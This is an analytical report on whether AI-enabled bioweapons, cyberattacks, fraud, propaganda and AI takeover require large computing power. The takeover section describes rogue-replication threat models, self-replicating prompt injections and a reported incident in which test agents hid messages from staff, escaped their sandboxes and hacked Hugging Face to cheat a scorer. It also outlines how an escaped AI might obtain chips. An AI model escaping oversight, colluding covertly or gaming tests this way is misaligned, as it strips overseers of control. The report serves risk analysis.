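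President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it, and AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. An alternative is to control the data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes that approved scientists train models on the most hazardous data inside locked-down computing environments, without being able to take the raw parameters away. Controlling data seems to fit the problem better than a FLOP count, although it cannot withdraw data that is already public.

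### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Language models do very well on written biology tests, but their scores do not show whether a beginner using a model can do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people recruited around Boston, most of them undergraduates, who had very little laboratory experience. They were given 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, and worked alone on five tasks that together represented producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus that is common in gene therapy and not known to cause disease.

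The researchers gave 77 randomly chosen participants access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour course on using language models, but no instruction in the techniques. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

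Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, against five (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. The clearest difference on an individual task was in growing cells, where 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group. This difference fell just short of statistical significance, though the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

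Participants in the AI group became less convinced over the weeks that the models were helping, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. The models often gave wrong answers on the task that required detailed work with sequences, and beginners would have had trouble noticing the errors.

Hong and colleagues designed their trial expecting completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because the trial was small and so few people finished in either group, it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results are good evidence against mid-2025 models giving beginners a very large benefit, but are compatible with a moderate benefit or none.

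These results are weaker evidence about later models. Participants used systems such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, since both the models and people's skill in using them keep improving. Anyone can now download GLM-5.2, which is probably more capable than any model in the trial, so the trial probably gives a rough lower bound on the help now available without any company's permission. However, the researchers made the work easier for the novices by supplying the laboratory and materials and splitting the work into separate tasks.

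AI helps novices much more when the whole task is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, roughly quadrupling the odds of a correct answer. On several of the tests, novices with AI came close to human experts or beat them. On a long-form virology test, however, novices with AI scored about the same as those without it.

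### What developers conclude about their own models

Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new kind of weapon.

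In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 judgement much less clear than for earlier models, and thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. It reached the same overall conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, biology experts who tried to plan catastrophic attacks with its help gave it a median of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert has rated any of the company's models as equal to a world-leading specialist. The reviewers found quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more, figures that turned out to be guesses, and few new ideas.

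Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, also classifies that model as CB-1 but not CB-2, because it had several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. In November the company decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold either. In the main results, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), teams with the model worked on a research problem for 16 hours, and graders estimated that reproducing their reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report from these exercises has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but doubts that these tests would reveal a sudden jump in advance.

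Much of this evidence depends on the judgement of small panels working for a company with a product to release. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* calls for new tests and independent assessment of the higher threshold. Other developers have made broadly similar statements. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that its models could help "people with minimal expertise" create biological threats, and reports Meta's claim that its Muse Spark model refuses 98 per cent of bioweapons requests. Meta's figure describes a safeguard that would offer little protection in a model whose parameters were public.

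### Is knowledge the limiting factor?

Every capable open-weight model removes some of the protection against biological weapons if lack of knowledge is what stops people from making them. A downloaded model helps them much less if they lack materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can still control the supplies, for example by requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

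Hong and colleagues' trial supports the view that novices lack practical skill more than written knowledge. About 95 per cent of participants failed to complete the core tasks in a stocked laboratory, whether or not they had AI. Written knowledge is no longer scarce, since Mythos 5.1 scored 58 per cent on a virology test where experts average 22 per cent. If novices lacked only written answers, the AI group should have done far better.

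But practical skill may be a weaker barrier than it seems. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. A determined group could also work for longer than eight weeks. Developers are also connecting language models to laboratory equipment, which may eventually replace some of the manual skill.

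The answer also depends on who is trying to make the weapon. A novice lacks nearly everything needed, and a model supplies only part of it. A state programme or a team of trained biologists already has the laboratory and is better at catching a model's mistakes. Anthropic considers scarce expertise the main barrier to new weapons for such teams. On present evidence, AI probably adds more danger by helping people who are already competent than by enabling beginners to make weapons.

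### How much compute the scenario needs

The heaviest AI user in the trial used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks. The example model from earlier needs 2×10^11 FLOP per token, so this would take 2.8×10^17 FLOP, or about 12 minutes on one H100. Even at the much slower rate for agents with very long inputs, a single Blackwell chip could produce that many tokens in under three hours. The tokens would cost at most $56 at the prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A research team might use a thousand times as many tokens and still need only a few chips.

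Large amounts of compute matter mainly for training a model that can advise on biological weapons. If a future model crosses CB-2, it will probably come from a developer with 100,000 chips or more, and that developer will control access to it at first. Open-weight models trail the leading models by months, so that control probably wouldn't last long. However, the lag was measured on general and hacking tests, and it could be different in biology. Compute is a weaker barrier to training biological design models, since a few thousand chips are enough for the largest runs so far.

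An attacker also gains little from having more compute than everyone else. Running thousands of copies of a model could produce thousands of designs, but someone would still have to make and test them, and one successful weapon could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

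## Do cyberattacks, fraud and propaganda need large computing power?

Someone still has to make a biological weapon in a laboratory, however good an AI's advice is, but cyberattacks, fraud and propaganda happen mostly on computers. An attacker with more computing power might therefore be able to reach more victims or try harder against each one. Small models on old hardware are probably enough for fraud and propaganda. Cyberattacks are more complicated, because attackers are more likely to succeed against difficult targets when they use more computing power.

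### Simulated campaigns on old chips

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) estimates how much computing power one person would need to repeat some well-known harmful campaigns with models that anyone can download. Puri, who works at the research organisation RAND, began with the average scores of over 5,000 models on six benchmarks, taken from the leaderboard of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The model size needed to score 35 per cent, a respectable result when the best was 52 per cent, fell about tenfold in a year. Puri acknowledges that tuning models to the benchmarks may explain part of the improvement.

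For the simulations, Puri took the scale of each campaign from real cases:

- **Propaganda:** 13,000 automated accounts posted about 65,000 divisive tweets in two weeks about the Brexit referendum.
- **Phishing:** in 2015 fraudsters impersonated employees of Ubiquiti, a networking company, and cost it over $46 million. The simulated version sends about ten emails to each of 1,000 staff.
- **Voice cloning:** the software listens to the victim, composes a reply and speaks it in a familiar voice, all within a second or two.
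- **Deepfakes:** an extortionist generates about 100,000 fake nude images.

Puri broke the campaigns into pieces of text, sound and imagery and measured the computing work each piece took on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip from 2017. Puri then repeated the calculation many times with different message lengths, model sizes and schedules, and raised the upper estimates tenfold to allow for extra work such as researching the victims. Ten V100s would still provide more computing power than the upper estimate for any of the campaigns, and they cost only thousands of dollars on eBay.

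The propaganda campaign is easy to check. Puri's settings allow for 50,000 to 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens each, from a model with 2 to 30 billion parameters. At two FLOP per parameter per token, the largest version takes:

100,000 posts × 100 tokens × 2 × (3×10^10 parameters) = 6×10^17 FLOP

At the speed assumed earlier, one H100 could do this in 25 minutes. The smallest version takes 10^16 FLOP, or 25 seconds.

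All this depends on models with fewer than 30 billion parameters being good enough, which Puri concedes is not fully proven. The experiments Puri cites suggest they often are. People recognised fake faces from a small image model only about 60 per cent of the time, and synthetic speech about as often. Claude 3.5 wrote phishing emails as persuasive as those of human experts, and several open models with under 32 billion parameters have since overtaken it in a popular ranking. Today's small models are also much better than Mistral 7B, a 2023 model that was one of the language models in the simulations, so the assumption is probably safer now than when Puri made it.

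### Ordinary work needs as much computing power

A government could try to stop these campaigns by restricting much smaller amounts of compute. Puri tested this idea by estimating how much compute five ordinary jobs require. The table also includes the propaganda campaign for comparison.

| Job | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day's calls at a 20-seat call centre | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Screening a day's email for phishing at a firm of 1,000 people | 10^14 to 10^15 |
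| Recognising objects during four hours of automated driving | 10^16 to 10^17 |
| Propaganda campaign, as calculated above | 10^16 to 6×10^17 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Training a recommendation engine once | 10^18 to 10^19 |

The propaganda campaign needs more compute than the two smallest of these jobs, so the figures don't quite support Puri's claim that every job needs more than every campaign. The email estimate also seems to contain an error. A thousand employees who each receive 100 emails of 100 tokens receive 10 million tokens in all, but Puri's calculation uses 800,000. The corrected estimate is about 10^16 FLOP, roughly the same as the smallest version of the propaganda campaign.

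Puri's practical conclusion still holds after these corrections. A limit on computing power low enough to prevent the propaganda campaign would also stop a biologist from predicting protein structures and an online shop from training its recommendation engine.

Limits on compute might still stop someone from making a campaign much larger, but Puri argues that size and impact are only loosely related, citing the Brexit campaign, which was modest in size but is thought to have influenced the result. That example is weaker than it looks, because a count of posts does not show how many people changed their minds. Puri accepts that for some other threats, such as drone swarms and mass surveillance, more compute means more harm.

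### What would make fraud or propaganda catastrophic?

The harms in Puri's study are serious, but most of them fall well short of catastrophe. The FBI put 2023 losses from business email fraud at $2.9 billion, which is small relative to the American economy. Fraud might become catastrophic if people could no longer trust payments, phone calls or official messages. Propaganda might become catastrophic if it provoked a war or mass violence, or helped someone take over a state.

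Sending more messages would not necessarily cause any of this. A thousand campaigns of the largest simulated size would take eight H100s a little over two days, but they would also need 13 million social media accounts that the platforms failed to delete, and an audience willing to pay attention. Fraudsters likewise need personal details about their victims and bank accounts to receive the money. More chips would do little to solve these problems of access and organisation.

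Personal conversations might persuade people better than posts, but they take more computing. Suppose a propagandist wanted to exchange 10,000 tokens with each of 100 million people. Ignoring the computing needed to reread each conversation, a model with 7 billion parameters could produce that much text on eight H100s in about 51 days. The example model from earlier, with 100 billion active parameters, would need about two years on the same chips, or 28 hours on 5,000 of them. The hardware a propagandist would need therefore depends on whether large models are more persuasive than small ones.

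Available evidence suggests the difference is small. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), whose work Puri cites, found that open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human comparison group, and as persuasive as many larger models. They concluded that increasing a model's size brings diminishing returns. However, they tested single messages, and a larger model might have more of an advantage in a long conversation, where it has to answer objections. Even then, renting 5,000 chips for 28 hours would cost between $280,000 and $840,000 at the prices used earlier, which a government or a rich campaign donor could afford.

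### How inference compute affects hacking

A model that is trying to break into a computer can run a command, read the result and try something else, so it has a use for more tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests with the security company Irregular. Each time AISI doubled the number of tokens a model could use, the success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points:

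success rate ≈ a + b × log2(tokens)

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings in tokens, each adding about 5.4 percentage points. If the pattern continued, reaching 50 per cent would take another 3.7 doublings, or about 660 million tokens. More compute keeps helping, but each further gain takes much more of it than the last. The cost is still small, at about $10 for the average attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens.

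Researchers at AISI later gave ten models up to 50 million tokens for each of 71 hacking challenges. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that all ten were still improving at that limit. The models received automatic feedback on whether they had succeeded, which makes it easier to use a large token budget well. Real attackers often have the same information, because they can see whether they have gained access.

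Extra tokens also let models complete longer tasks, as measured by the time a skilled person would need. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task that the best models could complete 80 per cent of the time from about 2 hours to 14. An hour of human work takes a model millions of tokens, and a week's work takes billions. A criminal gang could rent eight H100s, which could process a billion tokens with the example model in about 17 hours at their theoretical maximum speed. It could also rent eight Blackwell chips, which would take about ten days at the much slower rate for agents with very long inputs.

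Better models have a similar effect without any increase in tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks models could complete on a fixed token budget was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, using 20 times as many tokens gains about as much as waiting 13 months for better models. An attacker whose model is six months behind might make up the difference with about four times the tokens. This comparison is rough and probably understates how many tokens the attacker would need, because older models use large budgets less effectively.

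### Attacks on whole networks

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a weakly defended company and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. AISI found that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the last two, which are open-weight models, did not get as far.

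A harder range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted route to success. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73 million tokens and cost $168. For a model the size of the earlier example, that would be about 1.5×10^19 FLOP, or ten hours on one H100. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the attacker needed a better model, but running it took very little hardware.

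The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms, some Windows protections were off, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. But Zorz notes that a larger budget or a human guiding the model could have improved the results.

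In July 2026, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the newest frontier models, Aspen Digital reports. In November, Moonshot published the parameters of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The new model performs about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5, released in June, on three new cyber ranges with stronger security, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

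### Can small models find the same flaws?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, so they could repair their software first. This precaution achieves much less if small, freely available models can find the same flaws.

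*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* argues that cheap AI models can often find software flaws. Its author, Fort, has a commercial interest in the answer, having founded AISLE, a company that builds AI systems for this purpose. Fort gave eight cheap models the piece of code containing a 17-year-old flaw that Mythos had found in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight recognised it, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters for each token. A subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was much harder; one model explained it fully, but another declared the code safe. After a reader's challenge, Fort also tested six models three times each on the repaired FreeBSD code, and only one correctly reported no flaw every time.

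The main objection is that Fort told the models where to look. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* points out that the models received the relevant code along with detailed context and hints. An operating system contains millions of lines of code, and much of the work is deciding which to examine.

Fort responded in *System Over Model* by examining everything. A simple program fed about 35,000 files from the core of FreeBSD to GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time. The scan took ten hours, and the whole project, including other scans and tests, cost under $100. It produced hundreds of possible flaws. Fort's team reviewed the 30 to 40 that ranked highest and found several real bugs, some of which FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed. Small open-weight models could also find the 17-year-old flaw when the program gave them the whole file. But Fort says this method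 would probably miss many of the more complex flaws that AISLE's main system has discovered.

In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar independently tested Fort's program on about 50 FreeBSD files, using two open-weight models that each fit on a single consumer graphics card. At first, neither model reported the famous flaw. In repeated runs on the file containing it, one model found it 17 times out of 17, and the other kept it on its list in 11 of 14 attempts. False alarms were a bigger problem. Of 30 flaws that one model marked as valid, only one was a real defect. Having the model also check whether an attacker could reach the flagged code cut the list from 30 to 5.

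Very small models may also struggle with more complex methods. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), the engineer who added the faulty OpenBSD code in 1998 describes trying to rediscover the flaw with AI. A small distilled model could not carry out the procedure, so the engineer used the much larger GLM 5.1 on its developer's chips.

Small models can therefore find some serious flaws, but experts have to build a good system around them and sort through the results. A frontier model saves much of that work. It is also better at turning a flaw into a working attack, and Fort concedes that the small models fell short of Mythos at this. Neither side in this dispute thinks finding flaws requires a large data centre.

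### What would make a cyberattack catastrophic?

A catastrophic cyberattack would probably have to disable many essential services at once, such as electricity, hospitals and payments, and keep them down long enough for people to die or the economy to collapse. How much computing power the attacker would need depends largely on whether each target requires a separate attack.

If every target does, having thousands of chips makes a large difference. A thousand attacks like the one on Zero Energy would cost $168,000 at the price AISI paid, or occupy eight H100s for about 53 days. A million would cost $168 million and take eight chips 145 years, 5,000 chips 85 days, or 100,000 chips about four days. These times are theoretical minimums, and real systems could easily take ten times as long. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* also describes the cost of running a model as a real barrier for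 poorly funded attackers who go after many systems.

An attacker can avoid most of this expense by finding one flaw in software that many organisations use. A working attack is a program, so it can be copied for free. The FreeBSD flaw was "wormable", according to one of the models in Fort's first test, meaning that an attack could spread from machine to machine by itself. The attacker pays for the discovery once, and after that the attack runs on the victims' own computers. But a general-purpose attack may only give an intruder initial access. Causing lasting damage to a power station or a water plant takes knowledge of its particular equipment, and often access to systems that are not on the internet.

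AI already makes up for some lack of skill. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that people with no security expertise could solve a set of hacking challenges in under an hour if they could install Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They needed an Anthropic account, which the company could close, but no special hardware.

Defenders can use the same models, so how much an attacker spends relative to the defender may matter more than the attacker's total. Willison (2026) quotes Drew Breunig's argument that the owner of a system has to "spend more tokens discovering exploits than attackers will spend exploiting them". This may be too pessimistic for widely used software, because its developers can search the code before releasing it and share the cost among everyone who depends on it. Anthropic expects AI to favour defenders in the long run, but says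 that attackers could benefit more at first. Attackers also choose their targets, and may do best against small organisations and volunteer projects that cannot afford to search their own code. Giving each of these a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens would protect them more than any limit on large data centres.

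## Does an AI takeover depend on large computing power?

In an AI takeover, an AI system pursues goals its developer never intended. Unlike in fraud, hacking or bioterrorism, no person chooses the target or finds chips for the system, which needs computers to run on throughout. It could copy itself to machines outside its developer's control, then earn, rent or steal enough chips to grow. Or it could keep working from the data centre where its developer already runs it.

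An AI system that escapes from its developer's computers starts with no computing power of its own and has to acquire it while hiding. If it stays, it is surrounded by one of the largest stocks of chips in the world, but the developer can monitor it and shut it down.

### Escaping and multiplying

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, 2024), published by METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes a population of AI agents that nobody controls and that pays for its own growth. First, the developer publishes the model's parameters, a thief steals them, or the model copies them to another computer. The agents then earn money and spend it on computing power to run more copies, which earn more money. Once people notice, the population has to survive their attempts to shut it down, perhaps by spreading over many small, hidden clusters.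 Only then would it have the resources for large-scale harm. Clymer and colleagues found no decisive barrier at any stage, and thought the population could reach the equivalent of thousands or even millions of human workers.

They used business email fraud as an example of how the agents might earn money, and estimated that taking 5 per cent of the proceeds would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The FBI recorded $2.9 billion in losses for 2023, counting only reported cases, and 5 per cent of that is $145 million. This would rent between 2,800 and 8,300 H100s for a year, at two to six dollars an hour each. The agents would probably get fewer, because they would have to launder the money and pay above the market price to sellers who don't check who their customers are.

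Starting out takes much less. The largest open-weight models are about a terabyte in size, and a fast office connection of one gigabit a second could move that much data in a little over two hours:

10^12 bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10^9 bits per second = 8,000 seconds

Six of the Blackwell chips described earlier can together hold a terabyte in memory, and a server with eight H100s can run dozens of copies of Kimi K2.6. A population of escaped AI agents would therefore grow one server at a time, with dozens of agents on each.

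The agents on each server have to earn more than its rent of $12,000 to $35,000 a month. If they earned twice the rent and spent it all on more servers, the number of servers would double every month, growing from one to about a thousand in ten months. But agents running a model that anyone can download may find it hard to earn that much, because legal businesses can run the same model, and competition pushes the price of its work down towards the cost of the chips. Crime may be more profitable, but it attracts police attention. Agents running a stolen frontier model could charge more until open-weight models caught up, which currently takes months.

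In the Rogue Replication Timeline, a fictional variant of the *AI 2027* scenario, the first escaped AIs appear in mid-2026 after a developer publishes a capable open-weight model. By November there are about 100,000, and 70 per cent of them work on making money. Running 100,000 copies of the example model from earlier would take at least 5,000 H100s, which the fraud income could just about cover. The population reaches a million in early 2027, after a stronger model leaks. A million copies of the example model would need at least 50,000 H100s, at a cost of $0.9 billion to $2.6 billion a year. The upper figure is close to the total email fraud the FBI counted. A comment in the discussion of *AI 2027* puts the maximum for such a population at a few million, because the leaked model is so large. No such population was publicly known by December 2026.

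### Tests of the ability to replicate

AISI tested five leading models on the skills an AI would need to escape, using a benchmark called RepliBench (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025). Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, cover getting money and computing power, copying out a model's parameters, installing copies on new computers and keeping them running. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the families, and in 9 families on the hardest versions of the tasks.

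The models could rent cloud servers and copy out model parameters when security was simple. They had trouble passing the identity checks that banks and cloud companies use, and setting up copies that would last. AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves, but might soon, especially with human help. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* later that year, AISI reported that the best models had a success rate of about 60 per cent on its replication tests, up from about 5 per cent in 2023. These tests took place in controlled settings, where nobody was trying to find the copies and shut them down.

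An agent might also spread without copying the model. Text, such as its instructions and notes, determines much of an agent's behavior. If the agent can place that text where other agents will act on it, their operators supply the chips. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Self-replicating prompt injections exist* that its researchers had produced text in training simulations that led one AI agent to pass the same instructions on to others, much as a computer worm spreads. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), the company saw no effects outside the simulations. This kind of replication needs hardly any computing power of its own, but it is fragile because the companies that host the agents can filter the text or close the accounts.

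### Acting from inside the data centre

A misaligned system, meaning one whose goals differ from what its developer intended, would need none of this if it acted inside the company that built it. Developers use their newest models to write code and run experiments, often months before release. The agents doing this work already have chips, network access and some of the company's passwords. The table compares the computing power on each route, using the earlier ceiling of 20 copies of the example model per H100. The real numbers would be much lower for agents on long tasks.

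| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | Ceiling on copies of the example model |
|---|---|---|
| One rented server | 8 | 160 |
| Rent paid from 5 per cent of business email fraud | 2,800 to 8,300 | 55,000 to 166,000 |
| 1 per cent of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025 | 17,000 | 340,000 |
| Everything OpenAI used at the end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 34 million |

A system that diverted 1% of OpenAI's chips would therefore have at least twice as many as money from the fraud could buy. It would have to hide the diversion from people who already complain of a chip shortage. But it might not need to divert any chips if it could pursue its own aims while appearing to do its assigned work.

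METR looked for signs of this danger in early 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and answered a detailed questionnaire. According to a summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run inside a company without its permission. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that training rewards models for solving problems by any means they can find. When METR gave the agents very hard tasks, they routinely tried to cheat. An agent trying to get a better score has a reason to take more computing resources if it can, even if it has no desire for power.

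### The Hugging Face incident

Something similar happened a few months later, in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models on ExploitGym. Each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks requires a model to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access. A research model that OpenAI had never intended to release carried out most of the attack. It was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part.

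OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the events back to May, when agents in training found a way to leave each other messages on a shared internal system. Staff noticed some of this late that month, but the people who rebuilt the system in early July, after an outage, did not know how much it mattered and wiped the messages without realising it. By 8 July, agents stuck on their tasks had set up a new message board and got back onto the internet.

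*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI (2026) reports that they also used two accounts on other internet services to relay traffic and store data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. Meanwhile, agents gained full administrative control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. An alarm at OpenAI led to an investigation on 19 July, and the company linked the attack to its models the next day.

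The agents were trying to cheat on a test. Many already had the answers but believed that the scoring program would reject answers obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. They were wrong about the program, and the break-in did not improve their scores. Alan Woodward, a computer security specialist at the University of Surrey, says in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that the AI had not "gone rogue" but had done what it was asked, by cheating. Some agents refused to take part, including one that gave as its reason that the attack was clearly unethical.

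The incident is therefore weak evidence that current models are inclined to take over, but much better evidence of what they can do with their developer's computing power. OpenAI says that agents using an unusually large amount of reasoning effort drove most of the attack, and that the message board let them pool computing power from runs that were meant to be separate. In effect, OpenAI had assigned chips to hundreds of small jobs, and the agents used them together for a project of their own. Some agents did things that RepliBench was designed to test, such as obtaining outside accounts and recovering after a shutdown. But nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they copied the model's parameters out or rented chips elsewhere. They ran on OpenAI's hardware throughout, and OpenAI could stop them by ending the test runs.

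### Internal use and release

Much of AI policy concerns what a company must do before it releases a model. This would not have helped at OpenAI in July, because the main model was never going to be released. The company had also left out protections that its customers get. In later tests of the same kind, the model was more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems when it ran inside the ordinary ChatGPT software with its usual instructions. OpenAI also had a program that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on the original tests. The company estimates that the program's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

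Internal use is thus at least as important as release for this scenario. The strongest models exist first inside the company, where they have access to the most chips and sometimes the fewest safeguards. Rules have been slow to reflect this. California's law on frontier models did not cover the incident, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with that law and the EU's AI Act, applies to internally used models only "in some cases". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, regardless of release plans, but only once a model reaches its "Critical" level of danger. In September 2026, Astra became the first model to reach that level.

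In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Companies short of chips therefore have a financial reason to monitor their models less closely.

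On 20 September the new monitoring caught an agent in training that had found a gap in its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The agent was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. The alarm went off within 15 minutes and reached staff three minutes later, 北京商报 reports. OpenAI ended that training run. It then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any internal use in which they could operate tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). ChatGPT stayed online. The company announced the pause on 25 September, just after disclosing that its agents had done things nobody asked for while searching American government websites. In one case they had published already public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest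 models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a stop order. The breach came to human attention in 18 minutes, a great improvement on the two months between the first message in May and the investigation in July. However, the September agent acted alone and did not try to hide. A system that understood the monitoring and tried to avoid it would be a much harder test.

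Anthropic has had this problem too. It reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had reached real outside systems. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that someone had given these models internet access by mistake, so they did not break out. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* that, under current arrangements, AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay contained.

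### Could an escaped system gather enough computing power?

The main argument against takeover by an escaped system is that other AI systems would greatly outnumber it. Even 8,300 H100s are about 0.04 per cent of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Companies and governments could run hundreds of times as many copies of equally good or better models, and use some of them to find the escaped ones. Chip sellers and cloud companies could check their customers more carefully once they knew about the threat. The escaped population would also have to more than double every year to keep its share of the growing total. Even some people who think rogue replication is feasible accept that it could not compete with a large company for chips.

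An escaped system could steal computing power instead of renting it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The July agents took control of computers at two technology companies. But stolen chips are useful only until their owner notices. Hugging Face noticed within days, and a large AI workload uses enough electricity and processor time to be noticeable.

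An escaped AI system could also buy chips through front companies. Smugglers have moved about 80 times as many chips to China as the system could rent with the money from the email fraud. But the smugglers' customers had billions of dollars to spend, and the system would have to make that much first.

Human helpers would solve more of these problems. A person can pass an identity check, sign a lease and open a bank account, which were among the hardest tasks for models in RepliBench. Some people might help for money, and others out of sympathy for the AI. The most useful helper would be a government that stole a model and ran it in its own data centres, believing it could keep the model under control. This would end the AI's shortage of chips, but it would also put the AI back where people could shut it down.

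Finally, an escaped system could wait for better methods to reduce the computing power it needs. If they cut the amount needed for a given capability tenfold a year, then two years from now 8,300 chips could do what takes 830,000 today. Waiting would help if a takeover requires a fixed level of ability, but much less if the system has to overpower defenders, who gain from the same methods. It would help more if governments stopped legal AI development in the meantime, since the escaped system would not obey the ban. But the system would still have only a few thousand chips for its own research, which might be too few for each generation of models to build a much better one.

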